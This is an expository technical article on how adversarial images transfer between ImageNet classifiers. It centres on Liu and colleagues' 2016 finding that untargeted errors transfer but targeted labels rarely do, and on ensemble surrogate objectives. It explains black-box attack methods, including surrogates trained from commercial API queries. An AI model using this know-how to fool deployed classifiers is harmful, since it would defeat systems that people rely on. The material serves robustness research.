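# Ensemble surrogates and the poor transfer of targeted adversarial examples

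## Adversarial images and surrogate networks before 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original content. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute which changes to make. An attacker without a copy can make the image against another network, and the error often carries over to the target classifier, which researchers call transfer. The target's wrong answer is seldom the one the attacker wanted, however, unless the attacker has optimised the image against several networks together.

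### How an attacker changes a label

An image enters a classifier as a list x of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, each between 0 and 255. (Many papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1.) The network turns these numbers into one raw score per label. The scores are the logits, Z_1(x) to Z_m(x) for m labels, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

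p_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x))

The predicted label, C(x), is the one with the highest probability. During training, a loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image with correct label y is −log p_y(x). It is zero when the correct label has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

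An attack uses the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Adjusting all the pixels accordingly, in one step or several hundred small ones, changes the network's answer while leaving the picture almost the same.

The attacker may have one of two aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, the target label t, which the attacker chose beforehand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, wrote the two problems in parallel form, with x′ for the altered image, d for its distance from the original and λ for the weight on that distance:

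| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Success means | C(x′) ≠ y | C(x′) = t |
| The attacker minimises | λ·d(x, x′) − log(1 − p_y(x′)) | λ·d(x, x′) − log p_t(x′) |

The untargeted expression decreases whenever the correct label loses probability, whichever labels gain it, while the targeted expression decreases only when t gains probability. With a thousand labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 incorrect ones, but a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs t.

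Computing either expression requires gradients, and therefore the model's parameters, which the attacker has in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. A black-box attacker can instead use a surrogate, a network they have full access to. They optimise x′ against the surrogate, then submit it to the model under attack, called the victim model. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues measured transfer by the matching rate, the share of adversarial images that the victim classifies as the target label. Later papers call this the targeted success rate. For untargeted attacks, they reported the victim's remaining accuracy, so lower values mean more successful attacks.

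### Measuring the change

Two measures of distortion recur in this literature. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel value, usually 8 or 16 out of 255. Mathematically it is a limit on the L∞ distance, or max norm. The root mean square deviation, RMSD, describes the typical change per pixel value, where N is the number of values:

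RMSD = √( Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² / N )

This is the ordinary Euclidean distance (L2) divided by √N.

A budget of ε means that no value moves by more than ε. The RMSD is then at most ε, because no squared difference exceeds ε² and so neither does their average. An image within a budget of 16 therefore has an RMSD of at most 16, and reaches 16 only if every value moves by the full 16. However, an image with an RMSD of 16 can need a larger budget. For example, moving a quarter of the values by 32 and leaving the rest alone gives an RMSD of 16 but needs a budget of 32. This matters for comparisons across years, because Liu and colleagues set no limit per pixel and worked at an RMSD of about 23, which no image within a budget of 16 can reach.

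### Transfer between networks trained on handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported the earliest tests of transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their white-box attack was already targeted. They looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output a chosen label l, by minimising c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, while keeping every pixel inside its valid range. They repeated the search for different values of the constant c. Against AlexNet, a classifier for the photographs of the ImageNet collection, the method worked with an average RMSD of 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or under two levels out of 255, and the network labelled every altered photograph they printed "ostrich".

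Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on a much simpler dataset, MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, with ten labels. They trained several small non-convolutional networks, made adversarial images against each, and fed the images to the others. Two of these were sigmoid networks, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and the other with 200. Images made on the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger, and images made on the larger caused 20.3% errors on the smaller. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered images or on images with stronger random noise. Some higher error rates in their results are weaker evidence of transfer. For example, a heavily regularised linear classifier misread 22.7% of the images made against a lightly regularised one, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

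They also split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each, to see whether shared training data explained the effect. At minimal distortion, images made against a network trained on one half caused only 5.9% errors on a network of the same shape trained on the other half, against a normal test error of about 2%. When they increased the distortion in the same direction to an RMSD of 0.1, the errors rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused only 2.7%. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the amplified images. Both the training data and the size of the change therefore mattered a good deal. In all these tests they recorded only whether the answer was wrong, not how often the second network gave the target label l.

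Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Transfer is hard to understand on that picture, since two networks would have no reason to share their pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a different cause. Consider a linear score w·x and add a perturbation η whose entries may not exceed ε. The score changes by w·η, and the change is largest when each entry of η equals ε times the sign of the matching weight. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the total comes to ε·m·n. The change to each pixel stays tiny however large the image is, but the sum grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen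 in them, which gave them a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss. The targeted version instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of J(x, t), where t is the target class. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 (64 levels out of 255), the untargeted version raised the error of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep maxout network, built from piecewise-linear units, to 89.4%.

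On the linear account, adversarial images should transfer between networks. Any long enough step with a positive component along the gradient produces an adversarial image, so these images fill broad regions. Networks that learn the same task from similar data also end up with similar weights. As a check, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks into an ensemble. Images made against a single member caused errors on the whole ensemble 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for images made against the ensemble itself.

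They also tested whether different models make the same mistake. They made adversarial images using a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. When both models erred, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Two models picking among the nine wrong digits at random would agree 11% of the time. Across all the images that fooled the maxout network, including those the second model got right, agreement was 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the RBF network.

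These figures do not measure targeted transfer, because the attack was untargeted and the shared label was whichever one the images happened to fall into. Some misclassifications are much more common than others. In a later experiment on a commercial classifier, strong perturbations turned most images into 4s and 8s, and at one setting 89% of the 3s became 8s. An untargeted attack may therefore be enough to turn a 3 into an 8, but the agreement rate of 84.6% gives very little information about whether an attacker could turn a 3 into a 1.

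The evidence for linearity as an explanation is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly and found that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. That rules out the strict version, in which a single linear piece covers both images, but not a looser one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in steps from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target label's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The logit can rise steadily even when the path crosses many linear pieces, though a correlation of 0.9 would also fit a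 gentle curve.

### Building a surrogate from the victim's own answers

Attackers needed a good supply of labelled images to train a surrogate until Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) removed most of that requirement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sends images to the victim and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns.

The attacker starts with a small set of suitable images, about a hundred for digits, and trains a first surrogate on the labels that the victim returns. For each image, the attacker computes how the surrogate's output for the victim's label varies with each pixel, moves the image a fixed step along the signs of those derivatives, and queries the victim for a label for the result. Because the surrogate's output is changing in these directions, the new labels help to locate the victim's decision boundaries. Each round doubles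 the set, so six rounds turn a hundred images into 6,400. The attacker then runs an ordinary white-box attack on the finished surrogate. Surrogates failed to learn when the queries were images of random noise.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained deep networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and 36 hours later the service had a model with 94.97% accuracy. A surrogate that started from 150 other MNIST images reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the fast-gradient images made on it with ε = 0.3. When the starting set was 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%. Simple logistic regression surrogates, built with 800 queries, produced images that models trained by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. Amazon's documentation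 indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps to explain the higher figure. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also documented transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm, so the victim need not be a neural network.

These tests were only partly black-box. The researchers did not know the model or the training procedure, but, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, they had supplied the training data themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adds that customers trained Google's Prediction API on their own data, whereas Google had trained its Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own. The Google result therefore concerns a digit classifier trained on the researchers' data. An attack again counted as successful if the classifier output any wrong digit.

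Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a more accurate surrogate did not always transfer better. On a traffic-sign task with 43 labels, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42%. They also concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, but the effect seems larger than that in their results. Across nine architectures, at ε = 0.4, the victim's error ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

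### High-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner were mainly interested in testing defences, but their attack contains a control that bears directly on transfer. They replaced cross-entropy, which had needed the largest changes of the seven objectives they compared, with an expression in the logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z_i(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner term is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the target label t, so it is negative once t has the highest logit. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ. With κ = 0, the loss can't fall any further once t is just ahead, so the resulting image barely crosses the decision boundary of one particular network. With κ = 20, the optimiser continues until t's logit is 20 higher than any other.

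To test whether higher confidence improves transfer, they trained two models on MNIST, each on half the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40. Transfer rose linearly up to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. They also attacked a model trained with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. Transfer to that model reached 100% only at κ = 40. *TREND* (2020) repeated the comparison and confirmed that higher confidence improves transfer but requires larger perturbations.

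Carlini and Wagner measured targeted transfer. Their plot for the two MNIST models has one curve for images that the second model assigns to the same adversarial class and another for images that it merely misclassifies. In the accompanying text, they describe a plateau near 100% without specifying which curve they mean. Their measurement seems to conflict with the claim by Liu and colleagues to be the first to study whether targeted examples transfer with their target labels. It is unclear which study came first, because Carlini and Wagner revised their paper after it first appeared in August 2016. Liu and colleagues can safely claim only to be the first to study this on large networks and a large dataset.

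### What nobody had tested

By late 2016, the evidence for transfer covered many kinds of model but a narrow range of data. The table gives distortions on the 0–255 scale.

| Transfer tests | Data (number of labels) | Size of the change | What counted as transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | MNIST (10) | RMSD 15 to 36 | any wrong label |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST (10) | ε = 64 | any wrong label; agreement on a label nobody chose |
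| Papernot and colleagues | MNIST (10), traffic signs (43) | ε up to 77 in the main tests | any wrong label |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST (10) | grows with κ | any wrong label; also the target label |

Perturbation budgets of 64 or 77 are tolerable on MNIST, where each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digit, but they would be obvious on a photograph. ImageNet also has a thousand labels, many of them closely related, and a network such as Inception v3 takes 268,203 pixel values as input, compared with 784 for an MNIST classifier. The one ImageNet exception that Liu and colleagues knew of was concurrent work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on many images and across networks. That work covered only untargeted attacks.

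Targeted attacks on ImageNet were easy when the attacker had full access to the network and could take more than one step. Against Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the target label every time, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 1.5 levels out of 255. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 2% of the time, and an iterated version succeeded 99% of the time. It was still untested whether the target label would carry over to a network the attacker had not used, and Liu and colleagues found that it almost never did.

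## 2016–2017: wrong answers transfer between ImageNet networks, chosen labels do not

### Five networks and a hundred photographs

Liu and colleagues presented their experiments at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations. They downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 differ mainly in their number of layers and use shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of them. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, and GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side. Accuracy on the full validation set ranged from 68.3% (VGG-16) to 74.6% (ResNet-152). Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other four as victims, for twenty surrogate–victim pairs.

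The test images were 100 validation photographs, drawn at random from those that all five networks classified correctly, because a photograph that the victim already misclassifies is no use for measuring an attack. For the targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues picked each target label by hand so that its meaning was far from the true one. For example, they tried to get a pug classified as a sea lion, a viaduct as a window screen and broccoli as a hamster. They published the list of images and target labels, although their released code supports only GoogLeNet.

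They made the images by minimising the untargeted and targeted expressions given earlier with λ set to zero, so the objective did not penalise large changes. They could do this because Adam, a standard optimiser, finds an adversarial image near the starting photograph even without a penalty. Its learning rate largely determines how far the image moves. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first step changes every pixel value by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. With a learning rate of 4 and 100 steps, after which the loss had levelled off, the average RMSD was between 22.5 and 23.8, or about 9% of the pixel range. An alternative objective that penalised any departure from a chosen distance gave similar transfer in preliminary tests.

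### Results for the twenty pairs

The first number in each cell is the victim's accuracy, in per cent, on the untargeted images, and the second is the matching rate for the targeted ones.

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 13 / 2 | 18 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 11 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 19 / 3 | – | 21 / 3 | 21 / 2 | 12 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23 / 4 | 20 / 2 | – | 21 / 1 | 18 / 1 |
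| VGG-16 | 22 / 2 | 17 / 1 | 17 / 2 | – | 5 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 39 / 1 | 38 / 1 | 34 / 0 | 19 / 1 | – |

Both attacks worked on every image when tested on the surrogate. On the other networks, accuracy on the untargeted images ranged from 5% to 39% and averaged 20%, so an image made on one network fooled another about four times in five. The targeted images produced the target label 0% to 4% of the time, with 31 successes in 2,000 attempts across all twenty pairs.

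Liu and colleagues also measured top-5 rates, meaning how often a label was among the victim's five highest-scoring ones. The correct label was still in the top five for 15% to 71% of the untargeted images, 42% on average. So in just over a quarter of the errors, the correct label had only dropped to between second and fifth place. For the targeted images, the target label was in the top five 5% to 11% of the time between two ResNets and 1% to 5% of the time for all other pairs. The attack raised the target label's score a little on closely related networks, but seldom enough to put it first.

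For the five ImageNet networks, Liu and colleagues reported only whether the targeted images received the target label, so the images may have caused many other errors on the victim networks.

### Larger changes, random noise and single steps

The matching rates may have been low because the images had not been changed enough. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate until the RMSD reached about 31. The matching rate on the other networks was then between 0% and 5%. Of 2,000 attempts, 30 succeeded, compared with 31 before. The top-5 rate was at most 10%. Success on the surrogates fell slightly, to between 97% and 99%.

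Untargeted images with much smaller changes also rarely transferred. With a learning rate of 0.125, they had an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 and always fooled their own surrogate, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. On average about 8% transferred, compared with about 80% at an RMSD of 23. Most of the untargeted transfer in the study therefore depended on distortion well above the minimum needed to fool the surrogate. Liu and colleagues gave no figures for targeted images at this low distortion.

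To check whether the size of the change alone caused the errors, they added Gaussian noise to the same photographs, with 100 random draws for each. With noise at an average RMSD of 23.6, the networks still classified between 67% (GoogLeNet) and 86% (ResNet-101) of the images correctly, and none output the target label. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive of the five to noise, which explains some of the low numbers in its column but not most of them, since adversarial changes of about the same size left it with only 5% to 18% correct answers.

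They also tried two single-step attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the fast gradient method, a variant that moves along the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more. For untargeted attacks at an RMSD of about 23, the fast gradient method transferred about as well as the 100-step optimisation, and other networks still classified 7% to 25% of the images correctly. The sign method was somewhat worse, at 8% to 46%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a large enough step in a single direction fooled ResNet-152 on every photograph, but some photographs needed an RMSD of up to 81 with the gradient and 87 with its sign. For one photograph, the step sizes that fooled ResNet-152 formed four separate intervals, with correct answers between them.

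Targeted single-step attacks almost always failed. Liu and colleagues found that the fast gradient method reached the target label for one photograph in 100 on its own surrogate, whichever network they used, and 0% to 2% of the time on other networks. Larger steps did not help. Carlini and Wagner had seen similar results with the sign method on Inception v3. Single-step attacks probably fail because all the images they can produce from a photograph lie on one straight line, which crosses the regions of only a few labels.

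This failure also casts some doubt on the small successes of the slower attack. Eleven of the twenty pairs had a matching rate of exactly 1%, or one photograph. Perhaps one photograph had a target label so easy that even a crude attack on the wrong network could reach it. The published totals don't identify the photographs, so we can't check this.

### The same mistake effect

Goodfellow and colleagues had found that different digit classifiers often make the same wrong prediction. Liu and colleagues looked for this on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels for each image instead of nine. They made untargeted adversarial images on VGG-16 and, for each pair of networks, counted how often the two gave the same wrong label to images they both misclassified. Agreement ranged from 13% (GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) to 40% (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). They called this the same mistake effect. Single-step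 attacks gave almost the same range, 13% to 43%.

Some wrong labels are far more common than others, so the roughly 0.1% agreement expected if two networks picked wrong labels at random is too low a baseline. VGG-16 labeled 15% of the images "jigsaw puzzle" and ResNet-50 gave 12% the same label. "African chameleon" and "prayer rug" were also frequent. If the two networks had assigned their common labels at these rates regardless of the image, they would have agreed only about 2% of the time. They agreed on 23% of the images, so the shared error must depend on the particular image.

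This agreement did not let an attacker choose the victim's answer because, as with the digits, the attacker had no say in the shared label. With VGG-16 as surrogate and GoogLeNet as victim, GoogLeNet misclassified 95 of the 100 untargeted images and gave 16 of them the same wrong label as VGG-16. When Liu and colleagues fixed the label in advance, GoogLeNet gave it for one image. An attacker might still succeed fairly often if a label such as "jigsaw puzzle" would do.

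Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues later studied 289,244 images that had fooled a network other than their surrogate, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). The attacks had aimed at randomly selected labels, but any wrong answer counted as transfer. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was one of the top five predictions for the unaltered photograph. (A raw count in the paper works out nearer 75%.) Of the images made from photographs of dogs and their wild relatives, 85% were given another label from the same group. So even when an attack aims at a random label, the second network tends to output one it already ranked highly for the original photograph.

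The labels "jigsaw puzzle" and "prayer rug" reported by Liu and colleagues do not look like plausible second guesses, and the size of the change to the images may explain the difference. Ozbulak and colleagues saved the version of each image with the smallest change that fooled the other network, which favours nearby labels. Liu and colleagues ran all 100 steps and ended with heavily altered images.

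In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda et al. (2023) found that adversarial images tend to cause the same mistake on both networks, but that different mistakes occur even between similar networks, whatever the size of the perturbation. The three datasets in that study had ten labels each, according to its supplement, so its exact rates do not carry over to ImageNet. Liu and colleagues also found different mistakes between similar networks. When two ResNets both misclassified an image, they gave different wrong labels 60% to 71% of the time.

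### What a sample of 100 images can establish

Each percentage in the main table is a count out of 100, and another 100 photographs would have given somewhat different counts. The upper limit of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have that chance. For zero successes, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p is 3.6%. The table gives these intervals for the lowest and highest results, and counts an untargeted attack as a success when the victim gave any wrong label.

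| Result at an RMSD of about 23 | Successes out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, weakest pair (GoogLeNet to ResNet-50) | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| Targeted, most common result | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Targeted, strongest pair (ResNet-50 to ResNet-152) | 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| Untargeted, weakest pair (GoogLeNet to ResNet-152) | 61 | 50.7% to 70.6% |
| Untargeted, strongest pair (VGG-16 to GoogLeNet) | 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% |

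The main finding easily holds despite this uncertainty. The lowest plausible rate for the weakest untargeted pair is still five times the highest plausible rate for the strongest targeted pair. "Almost never" describes the transfer of targeted images better than "never", since a rate of 4% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is hard to reconcile with a true rate of zero.

Across all twenty pairs, 31 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, or 1.6%. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of about 1.1% to 2.2%, but the true uncertainty is larger because every pair uses the same 100 photographs and target labels.

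The evidence for finer comparisons between pairs is much weaker. Liu and colleagues observed that images made on one ResNet do not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than images made on other kinds of network. For example, ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made on VGG-16, compared with 18% and 21% of those made on the other two ResNets. These differences amount to one and four photographs, which is too few to show that belonging to the same family is irrelevant, and the top-5 targeted rates suggest that it matters.

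Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much untargeted transfer depends on the choice of images. They computed transfer rates for 1,000 randomly drawn images and repeated the draw 10,000 times. For the same pair of networks, the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Chance alone would give nearly the same spread, because at a rate near 50% the standard error for 1,000 images is 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws lie almost four standard errors either side of the average. For 100 images the standard error is 5 points, so the percentages of Liu and colleagues, which come from 100 images, are about three times as uncertain as those from 1,000.

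### Filtered photographs and distant labels

Keeping only the photographs that all five networks classify correctly selects for easier ones. Borderline photographs, where a small change might be enough to alter the answer, are more likely to be excluded. This probably made untargeted transfer look a little weaker than it would if only the surrogate and one victim had to classify each photograph correctly.

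In the same study, Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the 19,025 photographs, 38% of the validation set, that seven networks all classified correctly. But about half of these changed label on at least one network when the researchers added random noise or altered the contrast. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, 51% of the adversarial examples made from these fragile photographs transferred, compared with 15% of those made from the others. A set of 100 photographs could contain more or fewer fragile ones by chance. The set used by Liu and colleagues did contain some, because Gaussian noise alone changed 14% to 33% of the answers. But no mix of photographs would bring a matching rate of about 1% close to an untargeted success rate of 80%.

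The choice of distant target labels probably had more effect on the targeted figures. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) gives the example of a cat, which an attacker can turn into a dog more easily than into an airplane, and warns that results fluctuate when researchers select target labels at random. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, measured the effect by ranking all 1,000 labels according to the model's prediction for the unaltered photograph and then attacking towards labels at different ranks. Their attack was much stronger than the one from 2016, so the trend matters here more than the level. With cross-entropy, the targeted success rate fell as follows:

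| Rank of the target label | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |

An attack towards the second-ranked label is nearly untargeted, since an untargeted attack would often produce that label anyway. Liu and colleagues excluded this easy case by choosing distant labels, so their matching rate better measures control over the victim's answer. This choice also made their figures lower than an average over random labels would have been.

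The effect is probably small compared with the gap they found. A random label ranks around 500th on average, and at that rank Zhao and colleagues' success rate was 1.7 times the rate for the last-ranked label. If the labels hand-picked in 2016 were as difficult as last-ranked ones, and the same ratio held for a much weaker attack, random labels would have raised the average matching rate from 1.6% to perhaps 3%. Both assumptions are rough, and the first may fail because a label distant in meaning need not have a low rank.

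### Distortion, and a wider range of networks

Liu and colleagues changed their images by an RMSD of about 23, so the average squared change was at least twice what a later budget of 16 allows and eight times what a budget of 8 allows. Their high untargeted rates are therefore not directly comparable with later results and would presumably be lower under a modern budget. The target labels failed to transfer even though the attack could make larger changes than later attacks could.

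Zhao and colleagues confirmed that distortion was not the obstacle. With a budget of 16, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same cross-entropy loss, they used more steps and random changes to the image during optimisation, and reached the target label on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 42.6% of the time. The size of the change does matter once an attack works. When they halved the budget to 8, the success rate of their best attack on DenseNet-121 fell from 75.9% to 44.5%. Some pairs stayed near zero with cross-entropy, including VGG-16 to ResNet-50 at 0.6%, for which Liu and colleagues had recorded 2%.

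Others soon ran into the same difficulty. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, one team concludes that its targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust", although a decent share of its untargeted images fooled held-out networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites another large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures.

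Untargeted transfer is less general than it looked in 2017. All five networks were convolutional, and three were versions of one design. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tested 12 attack methods on 18 models of four types and concluded that researchers often overestimate transfer, and that no single adversarial example fools all the popular models. The gap is widest between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention. Ozbulak and colleagues, in their study of source images, found that images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 in 32% of cases but two vision transformers in only 4% and 3%. Their attacks aimed at random labels, which makes them less suited to causing arbitrary errors than the attacks of Liu and colleagues, but the drop from one type of network to another is large.

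Targeted transfer to transformers is still poor. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, chose target labels at random and tested four transformer-based networks. A basic cross-entropy attack produced the target label on 3.1% of images on average across the four networks, and on 0.6% for the standard vision transformer. The best method in the comparison averaged 16.2% across the four and reached 6.4% on the standard vision transformer.

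## Optimising one image against several networks

Larger changes to the image had not made target labels transfer, so Liu and colleagues optimised each image against several networks at once. They hypothesised that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018) compares this to training a model, where the attacker trains the image and the surrogates are the training data. An image optimised against one network can depend on quirks that no other network shares, much as a model can memorise a small dataset. Using four surrogates discourages this, because a quirk of one network does not help fool the other three.

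### The objective and its gradient

Suppose the attacker holds k surrogates, and let q_i(x′) be the probability that network i gives to the target label t. Liu and colleagues looked for the image x′ that minimises

−log( Σ_i α_i · q_i(x′) ) + λ·d(x, x′)

where the weights α_i add up to 1. They gave every network the same weight, 1/4 with four surrogates, and set λ to zero as they had for single networks. With k = 1 this is the targeted expression from the single-network attack. With more networks, the attacker averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards, as if the surrogates formed one large classifier.

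The order of those two operations decides how much each network counts. Let L be this loss with λ = 0, and let L_i = −log q_i be the loss of network i on its own, so that ∇q_i = −q_i·∇L_i. Differentiating L gives

∇L = −( Σ_i α_i·∇q_i ) / ( Σ_j α_j·q_j ) = Σ_i s_i·∇L_i, with s_i = α_i·q_i / Σ_j α_j·q_j

The gradient is a weighted average of the networks' own gradients, where the weight s_i is network i's share of the total target probability. Networks that already output the target label therefore get large weights, while a network that gives the label almost no probability gets almost no weight, even though the attack has yet to fool it.

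Suppose four networks give the target label probabilities of 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.01. The mean is 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the attacker averaged the four losses instead, the result would be about 1.17, nearly all of it from the fourth network. The fourth network gets 0.01/2.92, or 0.3%, of the weight in the gradient of the mean-probability loss, compared with 25% in the gradient of the averaged losses.

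The loss also can't rise far here. If three networks give the target label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the loss is −log(3/4), about 0.29, however confident the fourth network is in the correct label. The mean of the networks' separate losses has no upper limit.

The same imbalance can arise at the start of an attack, when every network assigns the target label a tiny probability. If one network assigns it one in ten thousand and the other three assign it one in a million, the first has 97% of the weight, so the early steps are effectively an attack on that network alone.

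### Four optimisers and one image

Liu and colleagues ran a separate Adam update for each surrogate, with a learning rate of 8, rather than following that gradient directly. At each of 100 steps, they summed the four updates and added the result to the image. The loss had levelled off by the end.

Running a separate Adam optimiser for each network and summing the updates differs from applying gradient descent or a single Adam optimiser to the written objective. Adam rescales each network's gradient, so multiplying that gradient by a constant leaves the update unchanged. Suppose the gradient at some pixel is 100 from network A and −1 from network B. Gradient descent on their sum moves the pixel almost exactly as A alone would, but two separate Adam optimisers begin with steps of 8 in opposite directions, which cancel. A network with 0.3% of the weight in the objective can therefore move the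 image about as much as one with 33%.

How far the procedure departs from the objective depends on which gradient each optimiser received. If it was the network's own gradient, ∇L_i, the shares s_i had no effect. If it was that network's portion of the ensemble gradient, s_i·∇L_i, the shares had a small effect, because they change during the attack and Adam's running estimate takes some steps to adjust. Liu and colleagues do not specify which they used. Nor can this be determined from their public code, because they say in the README that they will add the ensemble models later.

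The steps were also large. If the signs of the four gradients at a pixel are unrelated, the first step typically changes the pixel value by 8 × √4 = 16 levels, compared with 4 in the single-surrogate attack.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

An attacker can combine surrogates by averaging their probabilities, losses or logits. Averaging probabilities gives the objective above. Averaging losses means taking the mean of the networks' cross-entropies. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging the logits, then applying softmax to the average and taking the cross-entropy. They argued that logits preserve the logarithmic relations between a network's predictions, so the average retains more detail from each network.

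Averaging the networks' logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each label and rescaling these means to add up to 1. The loss then has the same gradient with respect to every network's logits. The table applies all three methods to the four networks in the example. The last two columns give the size of the loss's derivative with respect to a network's target logit, which measures how much weight the attack gives that network. For the logits row, I assume that each network puts all its remaining probability on the correct label.

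| What the attacker averages | Loss | Pull on each of the three fooled networks | Pull on the fourth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Logits | 0.21 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Losses | 1.17 | 0.008 | 0.248 |

Only averaging the losses concentrates the attack on the network that still gives the correct label. Averaging the logits gives all four networks equal weight, so a large lead on some can offset a failure on another. If the target logit led by 10 on each of the three fooled networks and trailed by 4.6 on the fourth, the average lead would be 6.35. The combined classifier would then give the target label a probability of 0.998, and the attack would nearly stop while the fourth network still gave the correct label.

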